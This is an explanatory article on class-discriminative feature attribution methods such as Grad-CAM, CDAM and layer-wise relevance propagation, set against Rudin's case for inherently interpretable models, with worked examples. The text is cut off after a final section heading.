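# Class-discriminative feature attributions and their relation to inherently interpretable models

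## What it means for an explanation to tell classes apart

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The parts are words in a text and pixels or regions in a photograph, where researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. Deep neural networks, which dominate work on images and language, are called black boxes because they pass their inputs through millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can follow that computation by reading it. Attributions became popular because they offer a partial view into it. For example, a doctor whose software labels a scan "malignant" can see which area of the scan raised the model's score for that label.

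Suppose, though, that the doctor also requests the map for "benign", and it highlights the same area. The map then shows where the software detected something relevant, but not why it produced one label rather than the other. Critics say this happens often. Some conclude that the remedy is to use models that people can understand without a separate explanation, while others have tried to build better maps.

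### Logits, gradients and the deletion test

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes one raw score for each class it knows. The raw score for class c is called a logit, written S_c here. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function to turn logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_C))

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit does not change the probabilities.

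An attribution explains the score of one chosen class, the target class, which need not be the class the model predicted. In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on attribution methods, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) write the attribution map for class c as A^c, with one entry for each input feature. Every class therefore has a map, but whether these maps differ depends on the method and the model.

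The simplest method uses the gradient ∂S_c/∂x_i, the rate at which the logit S_c changes as feature i increases. In a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the gradient is the list of weights. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its feature. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact contribution of each feature, and the contributions add up to the logit minus the constant.

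Because deep networks are not linear, the gradient describes their behaviour only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Nielsen and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, to show how the gradient can mislead. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature a score of zero, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if the feature fell to zero.

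Newer methods avoid this problem by comparing the input with a reference, such as a black image, but someone has to choose the reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that hidden differences between these assumptions explain much of the disagreement among methods. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found large disagreement, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

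Nobody knows the correct map in advance, so researchers need another way to check one. The deletion test erases features in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and tracks the output. If the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used, the model's score for the target class should fall quickly. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, blurred pixels instead of erasing them, once starting from the most important and once from the least important, and measured fidelity as the area between the two resulting curves. Blurring is a compromise, because erasing pixels can produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then fall for that reason.

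### Rudin's case for interpretable models

All these methods produce post hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that was not designed to provide them. The best-known criticism of this practice is Cynthia Rudin's 2018 essay *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Two of her arguments are directly relevant to class-discriminative attribution. They are easy to conflate, but neither depends on the other.

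Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky beside two heat maps, usually called saliency maps, one for the evidence that the picture shows a husky and one for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, so a reader learns which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin attributes the resemblance to the tendency of saliency maps to highlight edges, which are the same whatever the class. She also objects to publishing only the map for the correct label, because that map would still look convincing even if the method drew identical maps for every class and the model were always wrong.

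The husky example is weak evidence. It is a single picture, the caption names neither the network nor the method, and Rudin doesn't count how often maps for different classes coincide. Brocki and colleagues describe one case in which they must. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and weighs them against each other, and an ordinary attention map displays the weights in the last attention layer. The map is computed without the classifier that sits on top, so it is the same for every class. Methods that start from a class score can have a milder form of this defect. Examples include some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time.

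Similar maps for two classes can still be correct, however. A model may rely on the same region for both classes, such as the head of a bird for two species of sparrow, and a faithful method should then highlight the head both times. But the two maps cannot explain why the model chose one species over the other.

Rudin also argues that explanations cannot be completely faithful. They "must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which inputs those are. Even when an explanation matches the model's outputs, it may compute them differently. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model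 to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the linear model produced similar scores in a different way.

This argument is strongest against the kind of explanation she defines at the outset, a second model that imitates the first. A gradient, by contrast, is an exact property of the network at the given input, so it cannot disagree with the network as an imitation can. It becomes misleading when people treat a local slope as a full account of the decision, so the objection to gradients is again about what the husky maps leave out.

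Rudin's remedy is to use inherently interpretable models, whose structure makes the explanation part of the computation that yields the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes the explanation of such a model as an exact representation of its internal logic. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and number of prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. A reader can see which of the three rules separated one defendant from another. Lipton points out, however, that a linear model with very many features, or an unwieldy rule list, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

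### The case for explaining models already in use

Defenders of post hoc methods point out that black-box models already exist. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), companies generally prefer off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and think about interpretability later, so researchers who design interpretable models are always catching up. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, describes another case, in which a harmful error is discovered only after deployment. A court may then want an explanation of that particular model, which a more interpretable replacement could not provide. Post hoc methods also don't reduce accuracy, since computing an attribution map doesn't change the model's parameters.

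Another reply is that the explanations are approximate but still have value. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, observe that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. They cite a study in which teams of radiologists and software identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency masks than with the black box alone. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) proposes a more modest use, which is to draw testable hypotheses about the model from explanations of single predictions.

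The radiology result is encouraging, but Hatherley and colleagues also report studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine, or made the team perform worse than it did with no explanation. The radiology result also measures the team's decisions, not the mask's faithfulness. A mask can direct a radiologist to the right part of the lung even if the mask for another diagnosis would look identical.

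Researchers disagree about whether switching to an interpretable model reduces accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. She notes that a well-known chart of it, from the American defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and no data behind it. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She also argues on theoretical grounds that finite data usually admit many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

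*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reports that in many instances interpretable models fail to reach reasonable accuracy, though it prefers them when they do reach it. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as contentious.

On tabular data, inherently interpretable models seem to be slightly less accurate than black-box models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across their real datasets, four families of black-box model averaged 0.917. An additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature and so can be read one curve at a time, averaged 0.900, and a plain linear model averaged 0.883. The additive model ordered about a fifth more pairs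 wrongly than the black-box models did, which might matter to a hospital but not to a marketing department. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this gap to interactions between features, which an additive model cannot represent.

None of this settles the question for images, where a single pixel means little and a model has to learn the useful features. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. For images, she makes the weaker claim that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

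### Three meanings of "discriminative"

Both camps want class-discriminative explanations, but the literature uses "discriminative" for three different properties. A linear classifier with three features, two classes and no bias terms shows how they differ. The weights are (3, 2, 0) for class A and (3, 0, 1) for class B, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Since every feature equals 1, gradient times input gives contributions equal to the weights. The logits are 5 for A and 4 for B, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.73.

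An attribution is class-discriminative, in Brocki and colleagues' sense, if its map changes with the target class and points to the evidence for that class. The second condition is needed because random noise also changes. The two maps here meet both conditions, because feature 2 appears only in the map for A and feature 3 only in the map for B. However, feature 1 has the largest attribution in both maps. If its weight were 30 for each class, and each map were scaled to its own maximum, as heat maps commonly are, the other two features would nearly vanish and the maps would look almost the same, like Rudin's husky and flute maps. The class probabilities would not change, because the larger weight raises both logits equally.

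A contrastive attribution explains why one class scored higher than another. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) seek this kind of explanation in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, where they look for the features that best separate a pair of classes. In the linear example, subtracting B's map from A's gives (0, 2, −1), which sums to 1, the gap between the logits. Feature 2 favours A, feature 3 favours B, and feature 1 does nothing to separate the classes, although it is the most important feature in both original maps.

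Erasing one feature at a time, by setting it to zero, confirms this:

| Features present | Logit A | Logit B | A minus B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Without feature 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Without feature 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Without feature 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |

In a deletion test that measures the logit for A, feature 1 is the most important, since removing it lowers the logit from 5 to 2. If the test measures the probability instead, removing feature 1 has no effect, while removing feature 2 flips the prediction to B. Both tests are valid, but the logit test measures support for A alone, while the probability test measures support for A against B. A good score on the logit test is therefore weak evidence that a map can tell classes apart.

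The conclusion about feature 1 also holds only for this pair of classes. If we add a class C with weights (0, 1, 1), its logit is 2. Feature 1 contributes 3 to A and nothing to C, so it is the main reason the classifier prefers A to C. A contrastive map therefore needs either a named alternative class or an explicit rule for combining all the alternatives.

The remaining property belongs to the data. A feature is discriminative in this sense if it carries information about the correct label, and the part of an input that carries none is a distractor. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) uses this sense and introduces Distractor Erasure Tuning, which changes the model itself so that its attributions improve. The weights in the example do not determine whether feature 1 is discriminative. If feature 1 equals 1 in every example of every class, it carries no information about the label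 and only adds a constant to the logits. If it equals 1 for A and B and 0 for C, it carries a good deal of information about the label.

A faithful map can highlight a distractor if the model happened to learn to rely on one from its training data. Deleting the distractor would lower the score, so the map would pass the deletion test. Conversely, a map can highlight the tumour in a scan when the classifier responded to a mark left by the X-ray machine. That map is unfaithful because it shows a discriminative feature that the model didn't use.

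## Grad-CAM: a separate map for each class

When Rudin published her husky maps in 2018, class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor, Grad-CAM, already produced maps that visibly changed with the target class. Both methods score the network's late internal features instead of its pixels and were meant for convolutional neural networks, the standard image models of the time.

A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers take the earlier feature maps as input, so their filters respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or a dog's face. The grids are smaller in later layers, but the top left cell of the last grid still corresponds roughly to the top left of the photograph.

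### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end very simply. Let A^k_ij be the value in row i and column j of feature map k in the last convolutional layer. The network adds up the cells of each map and then computes the logit for class c as a weighted sum of these totals:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (Σ_ij A^k_ij)

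The weight w_k^c connects feature map k to class c. Swapping the order of the two sums gives a score for each position:

M^c_ij = Σ_k w_k^c · A^k_ij, with Σ_ij M^c_ij = S_c

The grid M^c is the class activation map. Its cells add up to the logit, so it describes the last step of the computation exactly. The map differs between classes because their weights differ. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

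Most networks instead passed the last feature maps through further layers that mix all the positions together. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The drop was larger for AlexNet, an early image network, whose error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers brought it back down only to 44.9%. CAM therefore falls between Rudin's two categories, because its explanation is part of the computation, at least in the last layer, but getting it requires changing the model.

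### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients in place of CAM's weights. For a target class c, the method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit S_c with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives one weight per map: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.
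4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative values with zero (the ReLU function again) and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

In a network of the kind CAM requires, α_k^c equals CAM's weight up to a constant factor, so the two methods give the same map except that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. In other networks, the weights are only a local approximation.

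For example, a network with only two feature maps of four cells each might process a photograph with a cat in the top left corner and a dog in the bottom right. Map 1 responds to cat faces and map 2 to dog faces.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Gradient of cat logit, map 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
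| Gradient of cat logit, map 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | |
| Grad-CAM map for "cat" | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | |

The top left cell, for example, is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2. If the average gradients for the dog logit are −0.2 and 0.6, the same steps give a dog map of 0, 0, 0.6 and 1.8, so the two maps don't overlap.

The last step strongly affects how the maps look, because the negative cells it removes often belong to another object in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept these cells and used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But removing the negative cells also discards the evidence against the target class.

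### Why late layers separate classes better than pixels do

The chain rule of calculus suggests why stopping at the feature maps helps. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel x is

∂S_c/∂x = Σ_k Σ_ij (∂S_c/∂A^k_ij) · (∂A^k_ij/∂x)

Only the first factor depends on the class. The second describes how the pixel affects the feature maps. Pixel maps for "cat" and "dog" therefore combine the same pixel effects with different weights, and a strong edge in the photograph is likely to show up in the maps for many classes. Grad-CAM uses only the first factor.

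Guided Backpropagation, a pixel method popular at the time, computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that its maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph were nearly identical. *A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a collie and an Ibizan hound, keeping the 10% of pixels with the highest scores. The selected pixels hardly changed with the class when the scores came from plain gradients or from integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image. The paper's own method, which scores late feature maps as Grad-CAM does, distinguished the two dogs, but this is one picture chosen to illustrate a new method.

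Grad-CAM's class-specific maps have low resolution. For VGG-16, one of the networks in the Grad-CAM experiments, the map has 14 × 14 cells. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, and the smooth heat map is an enlargement of 196 numbers. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this low resolution is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids, but maps computed from progressively earlier layers got steadily worse at locating the object.

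Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map. The result is sharp enough to show a cat's stripes, but the fine detail comes from a map that barely depends on the class. Guided Grad-CAM can therefore show which region supports "tiger cat" and which edges stand out within that region, but it is much weaker evidence that those edges support "tiger cat".

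### Can people tell which class a map is for?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on 43 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers chose photographs containing exactly two labelled kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and made a map for each kind. Workers saw a map and chose which of the two objects it depicted. The test used 90 image-category pairs, with four types of map for each pair and nine ratings per map.

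With Guided Grad-CAM, workers named the right category 61.23% of the time, against 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. The paper reports this as an improvement of 16.79 percentage points. Random guessing between two options would be right half the time, so Guided Backpropagation did worse than chance, and Guided Grad-CAM beat chance by about 11 points. If people tend to agree about a given map, nine ratings of it give little more information than one. The effective sample is then close to the 90 maps, and the standard error could be as high as five points.

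The study did not test plain Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change with the class, so the improvement presumably comes from the Grad-CAM factor in the product. The study is therefore reasonable, though modest, evidence that people can identify the target class from Grad-CAM maps.

Workers' correct answers are not evidence that the network used the highlighted regions. If a program ignored the network and just coloured in the horse when asked about "horse", workers would probably still get nearly every answer right, but the map would explain nothing about the classifier.

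In a second experiment, 54 workers rated which of two networks seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, when both had made the same correct prediction. The more accurate network scored 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Workers preferred it almost as strongly with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the class, so their trust is weak evidence of whether a map is class-discriminative.

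### Whether the maps are faithful

To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image, mapped how much the class score changed, and compared this map with Grad-CAM's. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Even the higher correlations are low, since 1 would mean that the two maps ranked all regions in the same order. Some of the disagreement may come from the covered patches, which create unnatural images, as the deletion test does.

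Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) give more direct evidence of unfaithful maps in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, and the maps still had positive scores there. They report that most CAM-based methods can produce this error.

This can happen because the averaging in step 3 discards the location of the gradients. Suppose the network in the example ignores the bottom row, and the gradients of the dog logit for map 2 are 1.2 and 1.2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row. The average is still 0.6, so Grad-CAM gives the bottom right cell a score of 1.8, although nothing in that cell can affect the logit.

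A Grad-CAM map shows where the support for a class lies, but not whether that support was enough for the network to predict that class. Another experiment in the original paper illustrates this. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still located both animals. The paper reasonably presents this as robustness, but the network now gave "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, and a reader could not have guessed this from the boxer map.

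Grad-CAM maps can still help researchers find bias in a training set. The same researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on new images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. When the researchers checked the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy. The researchers used the maps only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by counting the images and retraining the network.

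### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have since replaced the networks in these experiments for many tasks. The class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM) of Brocki and colleagues use an idea close to Grad-CAM's to make a transformer's attention map depend on the class.

A transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. For patch i and class c, CDAM computes

a_i^c = Σ_j T_ij · ∂S_c/∂T_ij

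where T_ij is the j-th number of the token as it enters the last attention layer. This is gradient times input, applied to late features instead of pixels. Since CDAM keeps negative values, patches on the target object tend to get positive scores, while other objects get negative scores or scores near zero. In a photograph of vegetables, the map for "bell pepper" highlights the pepper, and most of the other vegetables count against it or hardly count at all.

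Brocki and colleagues measured class discrimination on 1,000 photographs that each contain several objects. If a photograph shows a golden retriever and a tench (a fish), for example, they run the fidelity test from the previous section on the retriever's logit twice, first with the retriever map and then with the tench map. A method that ignores the class gives the same result both times, so the difference between the two results measures how much the map depends on the class. In the table, the wrong-class column is the difference between the other two.

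| Method | Fidelity with the right class's map | Fidelity with the wrong class's map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM (average over 50 noisy copies of the tokens) | 827 | 4 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 643 | −38 | 681 |
| Integrated gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 |
| Gradient times input | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 350 | 293 |
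| Attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 |

Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, a method that combines attention with gradients across all layers, tie at 643 when the map is for the right class, so the two would score equally on an ordinary fidelity test. With the map for the wrong object, relevance propagation keeps more than half of that score and Grad-CAM keeps none of it. CDAM's negative value means that its map for the wrong object ranks the pixels partly in reverse, as expected if evidence for the tench is evidence against the retriever.

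Brocki and colleagues show that gradient times input produces similar-looking maps for a burger and a hot dog in the same picture, but its score falls from 439 to 6 when the class is wrong. The ranking of the pixels evidently depends on the class even when a person can't see the difference in the heat map. The complaint about identical maps may therefore be partly about how people display attributions, although this test used a transformer and the older comparisons used convolutional networks.

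The paper's discussion names integrated gradients as CDAM's nearest competitor, but in the results the adapted Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients, scoring 681 against 739 for plain CDAM. CDAM also explains only the last block of the transformer and the classifier on top. Earlier attention layers have already mixed information between patches, so a high score for one patch may partly reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

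Tracing explanations all the way back to the pixels remains difficult. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) reports that current methods for transformers often produce grid patterns that come from the patches, not from the image. Two recent methods also highlighted different features after an image was rotated by five degrees and shifted slightly.

They trace much of the instability to how a transformer layer works. Apart from a constant, the layer multiplies its input X by a matrix L(X) that depends on X, so the derivative has two terms, one that treats the matrix as fixed and one for how the matrix changes with X. DAVE drops the second term, averages the first over 50 slightly moved and noisy copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the input.

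Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps on grids of four pictures from different classes, measuring the share of positive attribution that fell on the picture of the class being explained. An evenly spread map would score 25%. Across four standard transformers, gradient times input scored 30% to 33%, the best earlier method for each model scored 50% to 58%, and DAVE scored 51% to 66%. Even the best of these maps therefore placed about a third of its positive attribution on pictures of other classes. The comparison leaves out Grad-CAM and CDAM, so it doesn't show whether the finer maps separate classes better than the coarse ones.

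### Two objects, or two similar birds

All of these tests use classes that appear in different parts of the image. When a cat sits beside a dog, a map only needs to highlight the right animal to pass. Rudin's objection is harder to answer when the scores for both classes depend on the same part of the image.

Bird species are the usual example. Zhou and colleagues used CAM to draw boxes around the birds in a collection of 200 species, and 41.0% of the boxes overlapped well with the true ones, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes raised the classifier's accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. The maps were useful for finding the bird, but finding it is different from showing what distinguishes its species from others.

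*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows that Grad-CAM can fail to distinguish similar classes. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. For a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species were nearly identical, and both centred on the body. When a network ends in a single linear layer, Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to the classifier's weights, so two classes with similar weights must get similar maps. Many pairs of classes in fine-grained tasks have similar weights.

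The feature maps from the earlier example can illustrate this if map 1 now responds to a blue body, map 2 responds to the grosbeak's wing colour, and the network has the final layers that CAM requires. For maps 1 and 2, the grosbeak's weights are 0.5 and 0.1, and the grandala's are 0.5 and −0.05.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosbeak, before ReLU | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
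| Grandala, before ReLU | 2 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 2.3 |

The whole gap of 0.6 between the logits comes from the wing, in the bottom row. But on the grosbeak's heat map, the brightest wing cell is only 15% as bright as the body. On the grandala's map, the wing cells are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and removes the only evidence against that species. As with the two sparrows in the previous section, both maps are correct, but neither shows why the grosbeak's logit is higher. Zhang, Gu and colleagues instead explain the difference between the two logits, as a later section describes.

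People struggle with such cases too. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran studies with nearly 1,000 participants on Grad-CAM and three models built to be interpretable, using images of bird species and other subjects. In the main task, participants saw a photograph with four predictions and an explanation for each, but no class names, and had to pick the correct prediction. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they saw one prediction at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the explanations from both Grad-CAM and the interpretable models are not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

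## Layer-wise relevance propagation: maps that ignored the class

The grosbeak and the grandala got similar Grad-CAM maps because the network's weights for the two species were similar. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another popular family of methods, produced near-identical maps even for a zebra and an elephant in the same photograph. The similarity between the LRP maps comes mostly from the explanation method, so this case supports Rudin's complaint more strongly than her own husky picture does.

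### How LRP passes a score backwards

LRP starts with the logit of the target class as the total relevance. It divides this relevance among the neurons of the layer below and repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Apart from the relevance assigned to constant terms in the network, the total stays the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the logit.

The rules differ in how they divide the relevance. Let x_i be the activation of neuron i, w_ij the weight that connects it to neuron j in the next layer, and R_j the relevance of neuron j. The basic version, called the z-rule or LRP-0, is

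R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj] · R_j

Each neuron passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In networks built from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region), this gives the same map as gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey note a practical weakness of the rule, which is that the shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because their sum is the denominator.

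The z-plus rule avoids this by ignoring negative weights:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k x_k w_kj⁺] · R_j

Here w⁺ equals w if w is positive and zero otherwise. The more general alpha-beta rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, then subtracts the second result from the first, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule.

For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs, an output of 1 and a relevance of 1:

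| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Relevance, z-rule | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Relevance, α = 2 and β = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Relevance, z-plus rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The relevances in each row add up to 1. The z-plus rule gives input 3 no relevance, even though that input had the largest effect on the neuron.

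### Contrastive LRP

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) checked whether LRP maps depend on the class. They took three networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet) and applied the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, which needs a variant for pixel values. For each image, they drew a map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical on all three networks. In photographs of a zebra with an elephant, the map for either animal highlighted both animals.

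Their repair, Contrastive LRP (CLRP), computes a second map for "not this class", subtracts it from the first and keeps the positive part:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

They propose two ways to compute R_dual. CLRP1 spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there. CLRP2 starts from the target class but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer. Since the z-plus rule follows only positive weights, its map starts from the neurons that count against the class. In both versions, R_dual has the same total as the target's map, so it can be subtracted without rescaling.

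The CLRP maps for "zebra" showed only zebras, even where herds of zebras and elephants mixed. Gu and colleagues also used LRP and CLRP2 to explain single neurons in VGG16, using a photograph of a toy shop. LRP gave almost the same map for eight neurons, while CLRP2 linked one to a toy lion, another to a gorilla and a third to a panda. When they covered the patch CLRP2 highlighted for a neuron, that neuron's activation usually fell more than the others' did.

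They then ran two larger tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The first was a version of the pointing game, which checks whether a map highlights the labelled object. They removed the weakest pixels until a chosen share of the map's total attribution remained, and counted a hit if the remaining area lay inside the box around the object. Both versions of CLRP clearly beat LRP at every threshold, but on VGG16 Guided Backpropagation beat CLRP at high thresholds.

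In the second test, an ablation study, they covered a patch of 9 × 9 pixels around the highest-scoring pixel and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

CLRP improved on LRP by more than a quarter on AlexNet but by only about 5% on VGG16, where Guided Backpropagation again scored highest. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change with the class, as the previous section described, so neither test can be measuring class discrimination very well. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a map that highlights this object for every class will do well on both tests. The zebra photographs are better evidence for CLRP, although Gu and colleagues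 judged them by eye.

### Why the maps converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, gave a mathematical reason for the identical maps. For a given image, the z-plus rule in one layer amounts to multiplying the relevance by a matrix Z, whose entries are the fractions in the formula. The whole map is therefore a product,

R = Z_1 Z_2 … Z_n v

where v is the relevance at the top of the network. The matrices depend on the image and the network but not on the target class. Only v depends on the class, and none of the matrices has a negative entry.

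A small example shows what happens to v. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix

Z = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

and suppose that one class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

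The classes' heat maps start as opposites but look the same after three layers. Each layer reduces the difference between them to a fifth of its previous size, so after 16 layers less than one part in a hundred billion of the original difference would remain.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Take an endless sequence of non-negative matrices that settles down to a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product of the sequence then approaches a matrix of rank 1, which means that it can be written as cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying such a matrix by v gives

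(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv) · c

The bracketed term on the right is a single number, so every v produces the same map c, only stronger or weaker. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the difference in strength.

The proof is based on the angles between the columns of the matrix product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a non-negative weighted sum of the old columns. The new columns therefore lie between the old ones, so the largest angle between any two columns cannot grow. Under the stated conditions, the angles shrink toward zero and the columns converge to a single direction.

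Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show that their maps have converged. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated a chain of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. Non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven of them the columns were identical to within the computer's rounding error, even when half the entries were zero.

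Convolutional layers converge more slowly. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch, so relevance from the top left of the image takes many layers to mix with relevance from the bottom right. The matrix columns for distant positions are orthogonal, the case the theorem excludes, so convergence happens first at each position separately.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

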